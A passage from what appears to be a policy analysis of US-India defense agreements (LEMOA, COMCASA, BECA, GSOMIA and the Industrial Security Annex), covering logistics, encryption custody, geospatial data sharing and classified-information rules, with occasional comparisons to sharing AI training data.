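His premise is partly right, because the two countries do share information about ships in the Indian Ocean (Khan and Banerji, 2026, *Convergence without cooperation*). But LEMOA is the wrong agreement to cite. According to the official descriptions, it covers supplies and services and sets no rules for data. Any breach would more likely concern COMCASA, whose consent rule limits what Washington may do with Indian data, or an arrangement that neither government has published.

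The Americans also had other ways to find the ship. Sibal told Krishnan that the Americans knew the Dena had attended the exercise and would be crossing the region afterwards. According to NDTV (2026), the commander of the US Pacific Fleet visited India in February in support of MILAN, so American officers presumably knew which ships were there. The United States has its own satellites, aircraft and submarines. This does not disprove the use of Indian data, but nobody has produced evidence for it, and the simpler explanations are sufficient.

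Nobody outside the two governments can check whether a shared position report contributed to a torpedo attack, because it leaves no visible trace. If the Americans combined the report with their own tracking, even they might struggle to say which source had mattered. An AI system trained or run on a partner's data would raise the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because a single record's influence on a trained model is hard to isolate.

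The sinking embarrassed the Indian government regardless of whose data the submarine used. Modi and the foreign ministry at first said nothing, and Jaishankar later described the event as part of the "reality of the Indian Ocean". Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, accused Modi of having "surrendered our strategic autonomy". Tara Kartha, a former official of India's National Security Council Secretariat, told Krishnan that Washington should not have embarrassed India like this if it expected Indian cooperation at sea. The attack revived the old worry about American bases, although India had no known role in it. India's secrecy about LEMOA probably made this worse, since the government could deny the rumors but could not cite a published clause that contradicted them.

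Khan and Banerji conclude that the war exposed the limits of the agreements. India sent ships to protect merchant vessels, but the Indian and American navies worked mostly in parallel, even though they had secure communications and a logistics agreement. Khan and Banerji attribute this mainly to politics, including India's wish to keep good relations with Tehran and the Gulf states. I think they are right about the cause, but the result is harder to call a failure of LEMOA, because successive Indian governments insisted on an agreement that would let them stay out of an American war, as India appears to have done in March 2026.

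### Did LEMOA expire in August 2026?

LEMOA's reported ten-year term ended around August 29, 2026 if it ran from the signing, or lasts until June 2027 if it ran from entry into force, as the terms of many agreements do. Only the agreement's text, which is unpublished, would show which date applies.

No public record has surfaced showing that LEMOA was extended or that it lapsed. NDTV's November 2026 summary of an American fact sheet covers exercises, arms contracts, military visits and the Wally Schirra repair, but mentions no renewal. The forum where the ministers signed COMCASA and BECA could not have announced one, because it had not met since November 2023, according to the *Business Standard* article on defense ties.

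The two militaries kept exercising together after LEMOA's possible expiry date. Between 500 and 600 soldiers from each country took part in Yudh Abhyas in India in September 2026, and the two navies joined Malabar in Japan in November. The simplest explanation is that LEMOA is still in force, through a later end date, an automatic renewal or an unannounced extension. But the exercises don't prove this, because the two militaries also exercised together before 2016 and paid in cash.

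The ten-year defense framework of 2025 does not replace LEMOA. Hegseth and India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, signed it in Kuala Lumpur during a dispute over steep American tariffs on Indian exports, as Telegraph India's *Rajnath Singh signals ‘new era’ in India-US defence cooperation amid trade talks* reported. Singh said it would give "policy direction" to the whole defense relationship, which is different from authorizing a supply officer to hand over fuel on credit. Such a framework can commit both governments to sharing more, but American officers would still need something like LEMOA to do it lawfully.

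## How does COMCASA protect American encryption in Indian hands?

COMCASA gives the United States a legal basis for sending India encrypted equipment. The protection comes mainly from American rules on who approves each device, who guards it, and who supplies the keys that make it work. Much of that system is public, because Washington applies it to other countries outside NATO that have signed similar agreements. The text of India's agreement is secret, and Indian officials disclosed only a few of its terms in 2018. Most public claims about custody in India are therefore inferred from standard American practice.

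### Devices, keys and the data they carry

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages the Pentagon's arms sales, sets out the rules in Chapter 3 of its *Security Assistance Management Manual*. The manual defines communications security (COMSEC) as the measures that stop outsiders from getting information out of a country's communications and ensure that messages are authentic. Authenticity matters as much as secrecy because it lets a pilot who hears a voice on an encrypted channel know that the speaker has a device with the right key, not an enemy's ordinary radio.

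The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for codes and electronic spying, approves these devices, which are called controlled cryptographic items. Some are complete units, such as a box that encrypts everything passing through a computer network, and others are modules inside equipment such as a secure radio. Each module contains the mathematical procedure for scrambling messages but needs the equipment around it to work.

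The device also needs a key, a secret string of digits that staff load into it, often from a handheld loader. Two radios of the same type can communicate if they hold the same key, but an identical radio with a different key picks up only noise. This is presumably why the manual treats a device without a key as unclassified. A rival could still learn something by taking it apart, but could not use it to read anyone's messages.

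The same principle applies to data sent over Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft, ships and ground stations automatically exchange the positions of friendly and hostile forces. DSCA's manual lists Link 16 terminals among the equipment that may need extra approvals from other American agencies or other countries. Under the manual, all data flowing between a foreign system and a secure American one is treated as classified, so Washington has to approve the disclosure of the data as well as the sale of the terminal.

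### The standard agreement and its statutes

Rosen and Jackson describe a CISMOA as the document that justifies releasing such equipment and data to a foreign military. It commits both sides to common technical standards and joint configuration management, so that an upgrade by one does not cut off the other. It can also let each military use the other's networks, including landlines and satellites.

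South Korea's version is public. The U.S. Department of State's *Defense communications* (2012) prints the agreement of October 27, 2008 and its annexes, in English and Korean, in 29 pages. Rosen and Jackson found that the published CISMOAs focus heavily on written standards for interoperable communications. An agreement that short, with that focus, is unlikely to contain all the rules for guarding individual radios.

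The detailed rules for guarding the equipment are probably in documents other than COMCASA. According to *International Agreements*, a regulation of US Forces Korea (USFK), a 1993 memorandum on communications security (COMSEC) requires the United States and South Korea to agree on a further document before specific equipment is released through a Pentagon sale. Rosen and Jackson likewise say that the terms for equipment in a particular sale often appear in annexes or separate documents. An Indian official called COMCASA "platform-specific" in ThePrint's *India, US sign landmark military communications secrecy pact at historic meeting*, which suggests that India follows a similar pattern. If so, even a leaked copy of COMCASA might not show who guards the radios on an Indian aircraft.

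According to Rosen and Jackson, the two statutes that typically stand behind a CISMOA set different conditions. Section 421 of Title 10, on encryption support, also governs accounting for the material and, unusually, lets the Pentagon pay most of the cost of supplying a partner with COMSEC materials and training. Section 2350f, on communications supplies and services, requires exchanges of equal value and the agreement of the secretary of state. These arrangements cannot last longer than five years, and the two sides must settle their accounts within 30 days of the end.

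COMCASA runs for ten years, so it cannot rest on Section 2350f alone. Either the two countries exchange supplies and services under shorter subsidiary arrangements, or COMCASA relies mostly on Section 421 and arms sales law, but neither government has said which.

### How Washington approves a device

COMCASA allowed the approval process for secure equipment to begin, but did not itself approve any particular radio. DSCA's manual has one set of rules for NATO members, Australia and New Zealand, whose releases follow allied agreements, and a stricter set for all other countries, including India.

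Under the stricter rules, the case for a release normally starts with an American need. The regional US command must establish that its forces have to communicate securely with the partner, or officials must identify a foreign policy objective that makes the release necessary. According to the manual, neither a country's desire to be interoperable with the United States nor the wish to support a weapon sale is enough to justify a release. The command then sends its request to an interagency committee on national security systems and a senior NSA official for a decision.

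They can give two kinds of approval. A "release in principle" lets American officials discuss particular devices with the foreign country in detail but not hand any over. A "release in specific" names the devices and how many the country may have, and the Pentagon needs it before it can formally offer to sell them. Most of the secure radios and data links that come with an aircraft require a release in specific. For some items, such as key loaders and the newest transponders that identify an aircraft as friendly, a country can get a general release with no limit on quantity.

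The manual also has a category of "special purpose" encryption products for countries in India's group, which they can buy only through sales that NSA manages itself. The air force or navy office selling the aircraft cannot add them to its own contract. Since 2020, DSCA has also had release rules for weapons with encrypted data links, such as a bomb that receives new target coordinates in flight.

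Some secrets on American aircraft have their own approval process, separate from COMSEC. They include military-grade GPS receivers and the library of radar signals that an aircraft's warning system uses to recognize what is tracking it. For the radar library, the manual lets Washington either give the buyer the underlying database, so the buyer can program the system, or send the database to an American facility that writes the buyer's file. With the second option, the buyer gets a working file but never holds the database.

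### Accounts, custodians and inspections

After approving a sale, Washington needs to know where each device is. The standard rules require the buyer to request a dedicated facility and two US-accredited custodians. This requirement was already in a 2007 change to DSCA's manual. The facility keeps an account of every device and key that arrives, moves to a unit or leaves.

American practice shows what protecting communications security (COMSEC) material involves, although instructions for foreign accounts may differ. On a U.S. Army form, people who receive the material promise to limit access to those with a security clearance and a need to know. Where necessary, two people must handle it together so that nobody is alone with it. Holders count it at each change of shift, daily, or just before locking its container. They must destroy an old key as soon as a new one replaces it, although a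 commander can allow up to 72 hours if there are no facilities for destroying it.

Other checks catch what the daily count misses. The U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS-1B* (2010), a manual for American naval forces, calls for a full inventory of the account twice a year. The Marine Corps' *EKMS for COs Handbook* gives commanding officers instructions for making spot checks and reporting incidents. According to STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of a Pentagon security checklist, the NSA or the military service that sponsors an account also inspects it, and the holder must promptly correct any faults.

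Since 2005, DSCA's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Equipment End Use Monitoring (EUM)* (2005) has required every American sale abroad that includes COMSEC equipment to carry a note mandating physical security and accountability. The rules now place all controlled cryptographic items under enhanced end-use monitoring, which means inspecting storage sites and counting items by serial number.

Who counts the devices depends on the country, according to DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). NATO members, Australia and New Zealand check their own. In other countries that have signed a CISMOA "or like agreement", American custodians do it, paid for through the buyer's purchase. In countries that have signed neither, the American military office that handles arms sales there does it. A CISMOA thus gives a non-NATO buyer access to better equipment and brings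 in custodians whose main job is to keep track of it.

COMCASA is a "like agreement", so under the wording of this rule American custodians should be counting devices in India. That would be hard to reconcile with the 2009 understanding on end-use monitoring, which reportedly kept American inspectors off Indian bases. Both could be satisfied if the custodians work at a separate site and Indian officers bring the devices to them. India may also have negotiated an exception. Neither government has confirmed either possibility, and this is probably the detail that would matter most to the Indian critics who called the standard text intrusive.

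The United States also controls repairs. DSCA's *Revised Notes for Communications Security (COMSEC) Enhanced End-Use Monitoring (EEUM)* bars recipients from any maintenance beyond what a unit can do itself, and from receiving repair training, manuals or materials. A faulty device therefore has to go to someone the United States authorizes, and the buyer never has a legitimate reason to open one. This protects the device's design but leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier for as long as the equipment is in use.

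### Lost devices, new keys and withheld keys

Suppose an Indian transport plane crashes near a hostile border and someone takes its secure radio. The unit reports the loss through its account. Whoever has the radio can study the hardware and may also have the encryption key stored in it. Until that key goes out of use, they might be able to listen to Indian crews or impersonate them.

If a radio is stolen, the authority that controls the network issues a new key and every legitimate user loads it, which shuts the stolen radio out. American documents show this system in routine use. The Army form requires holders to destroy keys that newer ones have replaced, and DSCA's manual tells foreign custodians to request keys for friend-or-foe transponders from a "controlling authority", the Joint COMSEC Management Office at an air force base in Florida. We can fairly safely infer that replacement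 after a loss works the same way, since the point of changing keys is to limit what a stolen one can do.

A new key does not protect messages that Indian crews had already sent with the old one. An enemy who had recorded them before the crash could still use the old key to read them. This is one reason to change keys often, even when nothing has been lost.

The same system lets a supplier end the cooperation without recovering any devices. If the controlling authority stopped issuing keys, Indian radios would still switch on but could not join the network after the current key expired. This works only because keys expire, so it would not stop someone from using a stolen copy of a model's weights. The power to withhold keys follows from how the system operates, and neither government has publicly described it as a term of COMCASA.

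How much this would hurt India depends on who uses the network. Joint networks with American forces would close, but if relations were that bad, the two militaries would probably not be operating together anyway. Links between India's own aircraft, ships and headquarters matter more. Washington could disrupt purely Indian operations if these links run on keys from the United States, but it would have much less power over them if India generates its own keys for the American devices, at least until the devices needed repair. Indian officials have not disclosed which arrangement applies.

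| Control | Standard practice for non-NATO signatories | Evidence for India |
|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement on COMSEC | The buyer signs before receiving devices | Confirmed: COMCASA, signed September 2018 |
| Approval of named devices and quantities | Needed for most radios and data links | Not confirmed, but fits the phrase "platform-specific" |
| Custody | Dedicated facility with two US-accredited custodians | Not confirmed; the wording of the rule covers India |
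| Counting devices | American custodians, whom the buyer pays for | Not confirmed; may conflict with the 2009 understanding |
| Repairs | The buyer may do only basic maintenance | Not confirmed; Indian officials claim "full access" to equipment |
| Supply of keys | An American authority issues them for friend-or-foe transponders | Not confirmed; Indian officials say there will be "no disruptions" |

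### What India obtained in 2018

Indian defense ministry officials briefed reporters within hours of the signing, according to Deccan Herald's *COMCASA sets ground for transfer of US military tech*. They said the agreement built on the generic CISMOA text but was specific to India, took effect immediately and would last ten years. It therefore runs until September 2028, without the doubt about the starting date that surrounds LEMOA. The officials also said that the agreement did not commit India to buying anything, that the United States would not share data it collected under the agreement without India's consent, and that India would have full, uninterrupted access to the relevant equipment. When reporters asked for details, the officials said the text was confidential.

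ThePrint quoted an unnamed official source in very similar words. The two reports probably come from the same briefing, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. *US’ Comcasa Assurance*, a report in Little India, a magazine for Indians overseas, appeared just after the two sides finished negotiating. It described the assurances on data and reliability as legally binding but valid only until either side terminated the agreement.

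The claim that India has no duty to buy is the easiest to believe. It matches Rosen and Jackson's account of the standard agreements, and such a duty would be hard to hide because large arms purchases become public.

As the officials described it, the assurance about data restricts passing Indian data to others but does not cover what the United States itself may do with the data. This answers the Indian Army's question about Pakistan, which flies American F-16s and, according to ThePrint, had a similar agreement with Washington for ten years. The army's other worry, that the Americans themselves could read Indian messages, remains. A breach would also be very hard to detect, as the allegation about the frigate Dena showed.

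The condition that Little India reported also matters if India leaves COMCASA, because the United States would still have the data India had already shared. Unless the text has a clause that keeps the promise in force afterwards, an Indian government that withdrew in protest could lose protection for that data. That risk would make it harder for India to leave.

"Full access" seems to contradict the standard ban on repairs. It most likely means access to use the equipment, and perhaps a guarantee that Americans will not lock Indians out of rooms on Indian bases. It is much less likely to mean that Indian engineers may open the devices, because the United States guards their internal design most closely. The promise of no disruptions would matter more, because it addresses India's old fear of an American cutoff in a crisis, in this case of keys or spare parts.

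But it is unclear what India could do if Washington broke that promise. Rosen and Jackson say that Pentagon agreements usually contain standard terms under which both sides waive claims against each other and settle disputes by negotiation. If COMCASA has the same terms, India could formally complain that the United States had broken a "legally binding" promise, but it would have no court to take the complaint to. Congress could also pass new restrictions on arms sales, which a Pentagon promise would not override.

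The assurances still have some value. The United States wants India to keep buying American aircraft and sharing information about the Indian Ocean, and cutting off India's encryption during a crisis would jeopardize both. But that makes American interest the main restraint, and it would have existed without the assurances. The text is also secret, which weakens the assurances because India cannot publicly quote a clause that Washington has broken.

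India can protect itself better by keeping sensitive networks off American systems, and it can check that separation for itself. Paul reports that some analysts feared COMCASA would let the United States penetrate India's most sensitive networks, including those of the Strategic Forces Command, which controls its nuclear weapons. Nothing that officials have disclosed requires India to put those networks on American equipment, and because the agreement covers particular platforms, India has a reason not to. Paul also lists a data link, a speech secrecy system and a friend-or-foe system among the P-8I components that Boeing helped India develop at home. India can therefore use its own encryption for national operations and American encryption for joint ones, though it would have to maintain both.

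### What has reached India since

India had some access to American secure networks before COMCASA. ThePrint reports that Indian ships and submarines accepted sets for CENTRIXS, an American system for sharing information with partners, in almost all their exercises with other navies. The sets stayed on board only during each exercise. These loans may be why the Indian navy was, according to ThePrint, far more comfortable with COMCASA than others in the military.

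COMCASA removed the legal obstacle to permanent equipment, but there is little public record of what India then received. When it signed, India was waiting for 15 Chinook and 22 Apache helicopters, which the Americans had said would come without the sensitive communications technology. ThePrint suggested that India might renegotiate those contracts or order the secure systems separately, but neither government had announced a plan to do so.

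The evidence on the P-8I patrol aircraft is confusing. Paul writes that India agreed in 2016 to buy four more "with all technical features like a CISMOA member country". But India did not sign COMCASA until two years later, and until then American rules stood in the way of supplying the secure links. The contract may have anticipated the agreement, or Paul may have described what the aircraft could carry later. He does not report any refit of the first eight. In May 2021 the State Department approved a possible sale of six more, at an estimated $2.42 billion, but approval only allows a sale, and Paul mentions no contract.

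India ordered its MH-60R naval helicopters in 2020, after COMCASA, so the law no longer prevented the Americans from fitting them with secure radios and data links. Each device would still have needed its own release, however, so the date of the order does not show which ones the helicopters carry.

The MQ-9B drone is the strongest sign that COMCASA changed what India could buy. Deccan Herald reported in 2018 that Washington had given the lack of the agreement as one reason for not supplying armed drones. India proposed to buy MQ-9Bs for nearly $4 billion in June 2023, and the US government announced the sale of 31 in February 2024, according to Paul. The navy is to get 15 of the maritime version, and the army and air force eight each of the land version. COMCASA was probably necessary for the sale but clearly not sufficient, since more than five years passed between the agreement and the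 announcement. Most of that delay came before India's 2023 proposal, so it is poor evidence that American encryption rules slowed the sale.

Paul also credits COMCASA with the 2023 agreement between General Electric and India's state-owned aircraft maker to build fighter engines in India. This is harder to accept, because building an engine does not require an encryption agreement, and export licensing covers engine technology. COMCASA may have made Washington more willing to trust India, but that is a political effect, and other improvements in the relationship could explain it equally well.

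In August 2026 India's defense ministry signed a contract with General Atomics to lease two MQ-9B drones for the navy. According to IANS's *US welcomes India’s defence contract for MQ-9B drone lease* (2026), the lease lasts 30 months and costs about 19.4 billion rupees. The ministry mentioned advanced systems, sensors and payloads but not encryption. Because the contract is with the drones' manufacturer, it probably could not include the special purpose encryption products that NSA sells to countries like India. The drones could still carry commercial encryption, or India could get American encryption devices for them through a separate government sale.

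The lease will also outlast COMCASA's current term. If the thirty months run from August 2026, the lease will end in February 2029, five months after COMCASA is due to expire. If they run from delivery, it will end later still. The two governments will need to renew or replace the agreement before it expires if India is to keep receiving secure equipment and support.

If the two countries let COMCASA lapse, the United States would probably lose less protection than India. Each sale has its own security and accountability conditions, and Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act would still require India to guard American equipment. But India's assurance about its data appears to depend on COMCASA.

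## What geospatial data does BECA cover, and who controls its use?

BECA lets the American and Indian militaries exchange maps, charts, imagery and measurements of the earth. Most of this material is probably unclassified, though much of the press announced BECA as a pact for sharing secrets. Each side chooses what to share, and the usual terms forbid the recipient from selling it or passing it on. But neither side can take back data it has shared, so BECA is a closer parallel to sharing AI training data than LEMOA or COMCASA.

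### What the two sides exchange

India's defense ministry signed BECA with the Pentagon's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes American military maps and analyzes satellite images. Paul lists the types of data they may share. The table adds what each type records and a common military use.

| Data | What it records | A military use |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Ground heights, roads, rivers, buildings | Planning routes and finding targets |
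| Nautical charts | Water depths, rocks, channels | Keeping ships and submarines from running aground |
| Aeronautical charts | Air routes, airfields, obstacles | Planning low flights |
| Imagery | Pictures from satellites or aircraft | Updating maps and recognizing targets |
| Geodetic data | The earth's exact shape and fixed reference points | Making positions agree on both countries' maps |
| Gravity data | Small differences in gravity from place to place | Correcting missile and submarine navigation |
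| Geomagnetic data | The direction and strength of the earth's magnetic field | Correcting compasses |

Paul's list also includes technical assistance. According to Rosen and Jackson, this could mean exchanges of experts and training for Indians at the NGA's college. They say India was particularly interested in the agency's "geospatial information bank".

### Why a missile needs a gravity map

An aircraft or missile can use inertial navigation to find its way without satellite signals. Its sensors measure every force on it except gravity, which they cannot detect, and a computer uses these measurements to work out its speed and position. The computer has to get gravity's pull from a stored model, so any error in the model causes an error in position.

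Suppose a missile flies for five minutes beside a mountain range whose mass pulls it sideways with one twenty-thousandth of the force of normal gravity. If the gravity model omits this pull, the missile ends up about 22 meters from its computed position. After ten minutes the error is almost 90 meters, because it grows with the square of the time.

A cruise missile can correct this drift by measuring the height of the ground below it with radar and comparing the readings with a stored height map. If the map places a ridge 100 meters too far east, the correction will send the missile off course by the same distance.

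This physics explains the Indian official's claim in Defense News that BECA would make missiles and drones more accurate. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also said that long-range precision strikes need accurate contours of the land. Neither estimated the improvement. It would probably be small for a missile that can use a good satellite signal to correct its position throughout the flight, and larger for one whose signal an enemy has jammed.

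### Does BECA cover classified data?

The published lists and the press reports conflict on whether the shared data is classified. Paul's list includes "commercial and other unclassified imagery", whereas The Week's *India, US agree to share classified info for military purpose* (2020) reported that the two militaries could share highly classified information in real time. Defense News also called BECA a pact for exchanging classified geospatial intelligence, but the Indian official it quoted did not use the word "classified".

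Paul writes that BECA will help India get telephone intercepts and data on Chinese troops, but neither is on his own list. His sentence about sharing secrets in real time is nearly identical to the one in The Week, so the two should probably count as one source. The phrase "real time" also makes little sense for most of the data, such as the heights of mountains, which hardly change from year to year.

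ThePrint offers the most plausible way to reconcile the accounts. It reports, without naming a source, that most of the information will be unclassified but that BECA also provides for sharing sensitive satellite and sensor data, with safeguards against passing it to third parties.

The US statute behind BECA, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 454*, lets the NGA "exchange or furnish mapping, charting, and geomatics data, supplies and services" with foreign countries. Geomatics is the measurement and mapping of the earth. The clause does not limit the data to unclassified material, but it would be an unlikely legal basis for sharing intercepted telephone calls.

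South Korea's published BECA of 2010 has "Geospatial Intelligence" in its title, and both Korean signatories were intelligence bodies. This suggests a BECA can cover more than ordinary maps. But the usual terms, as Rosen and Jackson summarize them, include no rules for handling secrets.

New India Samachar (2020), the Indian government's magazine, describes BECA in more modest terms, as an agreement for "Geospatial Cooperation" that gives access to maps, charts and imagery of the two countries. The milder title could be just a political choice, like the new names for LEMOA and COMCASA.

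On this evidence, BECA mainly covers unclassified data but may also allow the exchange of some classified imagery. GSOMIA would protect anything classified, because it covers classified military information in any form, including electronic files. If the NGA sent India a secret satellite image, BECA might authorize the exchange, GSOMIA would set the rules for guarding the image, and equipment supplied under COMCASA could transmit it.

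### The usual terms

Rosen believes American mapping agreements all follow the same template so that they pass government and congressional review quickly. South Korea's BECA is therefore probably a better guide to the text of India's BECA than South Korea's CISMOA is to India's COMCASA.

Under the usual terms, the two sides exchange data for defense, peacekeeping or humanitarian purposes and charge each other no royalties or license fees. Neither may use the data commercially or give it to a third party. They can also survey uncharted waters together and send staff to visit joint projects.

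Signing a BECA does not by itself transfer any data. The NGA and its partner make a subsidiary arrangement for each exchange, which may cover a single occasion or a semi-permanent feed. Before a joint exercise, for example, they might agree to swap maps of the training area. A survey of an uncharted stretch of sea would need a separate arrangement. Either side can decline a proposal.

Neutral Austria has signed a BECA, according to Land Portal's *Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement*, although The Tribune called BECA "a military pact reserved for close Pentagon allies". Indonesia has had a mapping agreement with the United States since 1977.

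The usual terms restrict where data goes more than how the recipient uses it. "Defense" is broad enough to include programming a missile, which Indian officials openly gave as a reason for signing. Public descriptions of BECA mention no custodians or inspections like those for encrypted radios. Washington's main control is therefore the decision to supply the data. If it later stopped sending updates, India's satellite images would go out of date, but gravity measurements would stay useful for decades. India's control over any data it gives the United States is limited in the same way.

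The ban on transfers is also easier to apply to a copied map than to something made from it. The usual terms, as Rosen and Jackson describe them, do not settle whether giving a third country an AI model trained on the other side's imagery would count as transferring the data.

### The problem of reciprocity

BECA expects both sides to contribute data, and this was probably the main reason India hesitated. There is little public evidence about the negotiations, and Paul says only that Manmohan Singh's government worried about the effect on national security. But a country that only received foreign maps would have little to worry about, so the concern was presumably about what India would have to give.

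The data that India holds and the United States may lack is mostly about India itself. Detailed depth measurements off an Indian naval base, for instance, would help a foreign submarine approach the base or find the routes Indian submarines use to reach the open sea. Joint surveys could bring American specialists into those waters.

Rosen and Jackson answer the complaint that the agreements mainly benefit Washington by pointing out that the United States contributes much of the data, at virtually no cost to India. This is a good answer about the value of the exchange, but it doesn't address what India's own data could reveal. Even if the United States gave India ten times as much data as it received, it could still learn more than India wanted it to know about the sea around a submarine base.

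US law left room for a compromise. The mapping statute requires an agreement "for the production or exchange" of data, but it also lets the NGA simply provide data. Unlike section 2350f, the statute on communications supplies, it does not explicitly require contributions of equal value. India could therefore accept reciprocity in principle and still refuse to share a particular chart, if its BECA contains the usual clause making exchanges voluntary.

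It is unclear whether India also obtained a special exemption before it signed. New India Samachar still described the access as "mutual", so the principle of reciprocity seems to have remained. India's right to refuse is limited in practice, since the United States is likely to share less if India keeps taking data and giving none.

### Did American intelligence help India at Yangtse?

The best-known claim about BECA's use concerns a fight on December 9, 2022, at Yangtse, a ridge near Tawang on India's disputed border with China. Accounts differ on the number of Chinese soldiers. *India-China Border Tensions and U.S. Strategy in the Indo-Pacific* (Curtis and Grossman, 2023) gives an estimate of 300. An unnamed source in The Week's *Secret weapons at the border* (2026) says that about 700 had moved up, in two batches.

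The claim comes from a U.S. News & World Report article by Paul Shinkman, which the Hoover Institution lists under March 20, 2023. According to Fox News, Shinkman reported that the United States had told India about Chinese positions and troop numbers before the clash and had supplied satellite imagery. His main quoted source, someone familiar with an intelligence review of the encounter, said "the U.S. had given India everything to be fully prepared". Other officials and analysts confirmed details. Fox News attributed the sharing to BECA.

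A reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the US National Security Council, about the article on the day it appeared. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, the Cast of Ted Lasso* (2023) records his whole answer: "No, I can't confirm that." Governments often decline to discuss intelligence even when a story is true, so this was not a denial. The State Department and the Pentagon did not respond to Fox News before it published. No Indian official appears to have confirmed the claim.

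Indian accounts of the clash suggest that India could have seen the Chinese coming on its own. Lieutenant General D. S. Rana, who commanded the Indian corps in the area, recently told a seminar that "we could predict the time when they were coming towards us", according to The Week. He did not explain how in the quoted remarks. One of the magazine's unnamed sources said that soldiers could easily spot Chinese movements from the top of the ridge, and that India had used AI devices with facial recognition there for nearly two months before the clash.

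Sources on both sides have a motive to claim the credit, and both accounts could be partly true. Soldiers on a ridge can watch the slopes below, while a satellite can photograph roads and camps the soldiers cannot see. But if Indian troops had been watching the build-up for two months, American intelligence probably confirmed and improved a warning India already had, rather than preventing a surprise.

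BECA was probably not the main channel, even if the story is true. It could have covered the satellite imagery, particularly if the images were commercial. But an assessment of how many soldiers China has and where they are is military intelligence, not mapping data, and would fit better under GSOMIA. Fox News also credited BECA with better logistics and compatibility, which LEMOA and COMCASA cover, so people may have been using "BECA" as shorthand for the whole defense relationship.

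## Which rules protect secrets and technology once India holds them?

India's duty to guard American secrets comes mainly from GSOMIA, which it signed fourteen years before LEMOA, and from the conditions attached to each arms sale. LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA mostly authorize exchanges, while GSOMIA governs how India handles classified reports and secret components after it receives them.

### What GSOMIA requires

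The agreement has 23 short articles, as printed in the United Nations treaty volume. It covers information that the Pentagon or India's defense ministry produces, commissions or controls, and that needs protection for national security. The information can be spoken or take the form of documents, electronic files, equipment or technical specifications.

GSOMIA does not oblige either country to share anything. The Indian government told parliament in March 2002 that GSOMIA protects whatever each side decides to share (Press Information Bureau, *Security Cooperation Between India and USA*, 2002). Its definition of protected information also leaves out much important current technology. If an American company trains an AI model with its own money, GSOMIA would not normally apply, because the Pentagon has neither commissioned nor controlled the model. It probably would apply if the Pentagon paid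 for a military version and classified it.

Article 3 matches the two countries' secrecy labels. Top Secret, Secret and Confidential mean the same on both sides. India also has a lower level, Restricted, which the United States lacks, and American officials treat Indian documents at that level as Confidential with lighter handling rules. When India receives an American report marked Secret, Indian officials stamp it with their own Secret marking and the name of the country it came from. They must then give it protection equivalent to what it would get in the United States, though the details may differ because Indian law applies and Indian officials guard the report.

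Everyone, including a general with the highest security clearance, needs an official reason to see a particular document. India may not pass American information to a government, company or person in a third country, or use it for a different purpose, without written consent. It must also respect any patents, copyrights and trade secrets attached to the information, which matters to companies whose designs reach India through a military channel.

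India investigates its own people before clearing them, and Article 6 calls for evidence of loyalty, honesty, good habits and suitable associates. Before an American official hands over information, India gives an assurance that the recipient has the right clearance and needs the information. The Americans therefore rely on India's vetting instead of doing their own.

Many of the practical rules suit paper documents. These travel in two sealed envelopes, with the classification marked only on the inner one, and the final recipient signs a receipt. Secret equipment travels under constant guard. Anyone who copies a document must reproduce its markings and make no more copies than official work requires. Electronic transmissions must be encrypted, but the agreement has few other rules for computers. The limit on copies is much harder to apply to a file that a network backs up automatically every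 night than to a numbered paper report.

If India loses an American secret, or suspects that it has, it must tell the United States immediately. India then investigates and reports what it found and how it will prevent a repeat. It therefore investigates its own lapses, even though it has the most reason to be embarrassed by them. Article 22 provides a partial check by allowing each side's security officials to visit the other, after consultation, to see how its procedures work. These visits are arranged to compare systems, so they are unlikely to catch a careless office.

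GSOMIA contains no penalties and provides for no court or arbitrator. After a serious lapse by India, the United States could share less or end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Otherwise, the agreement renews every year. If it ended, both countries would still have to protect the information they had already received. COMCASA's assurance about Indian data reportedly lasts only until that agreement ends, so classified Indian information exchanged under GSOMIA is covered by a longer-lasting promise.

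The United States has long made GSOMIA a condition of access to its technology. The two countries signed a memorandum on technology transfer in 1984, but Paul writes that Washington also insisted on GSOMIA, which India refused until 2002. Dawn's *US, India move to resume arms transfers* reported the signing as the first step toward renewed American arms deliveries. India has since made a similar agreement with Japan, whose opening clauses, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also commit each side to protect the other's secrets. By then, American pressure was no longer the only reason India agreed to such commitments.

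### Why private companies needed an annex

The published text of GSOMIA does not leave out India's private companies, contrary to the usual explanation for the Industrial Security Annex (ISA). Article 11 makes each government responsible for security at private as well as government sites that hold the other's secrets. Article 20 covers any contractor, "including" India's state-owned defense companies, which implies that others can qualify too. Shukla (2021) gives the usual explanation and also mistakenly says that GSOMIA is not a public document.

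GSOMIA probably lacked a working procedure for companies to share classified information. Under it, classified information travels through official channels, which suits two ministries exchanging reports. But an American aircraft maker and an Indian supplier may need to exchange drawings every week. Each has to know that the other's factory and engineers have clearance, and GSOMIA doesn't explain how they would find out. It does allow the Pentagon and India's defense ministry to agree on annexes, and the ISA is one.

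India's procurement plans made closing the gap more urgent. Under its "strategic partnership" model, private Indian firms would build major weapons with technology from foreign manufacturers. Washington asked for the annex with this in mind, according to Shukla. The Hindu reported that the ISA would help American companies find private partners for several large contracts, especially one for 114 fighter jets. Janes, a defense publisher, says the annex is meant to let the US government and American companies share classified technical data with private Indian firms, and that negotiations took several years.

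Neither government has published the ISA, so these descriptions are the best evidence of what it contains. In the autumn of 2021, almost two years after the signing, officials met in New Delhi for five days to develop the protocol for exchanging classified information between the two countries' defense industries. According to The Hindu, they agreed in principle to set up a joint working group and visited Indian companies to prepare a road map. The officials in charge were the Designated Security Authorities, who are responsible for industrial security in each defense ministry.

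There is little public evidence of what the ISA changed. CLAWS argued in June 2026 that it had made India a participant in the global defense supply chain, but named no project that depended on it. American companies were already buying parts in India before 2019, and most of that work needed no classified information. The ISA may have helped particular projects in ways that are not public, but its effect is hard to separate from trade that would have happened anyway.

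### How an Indian company gets clearance

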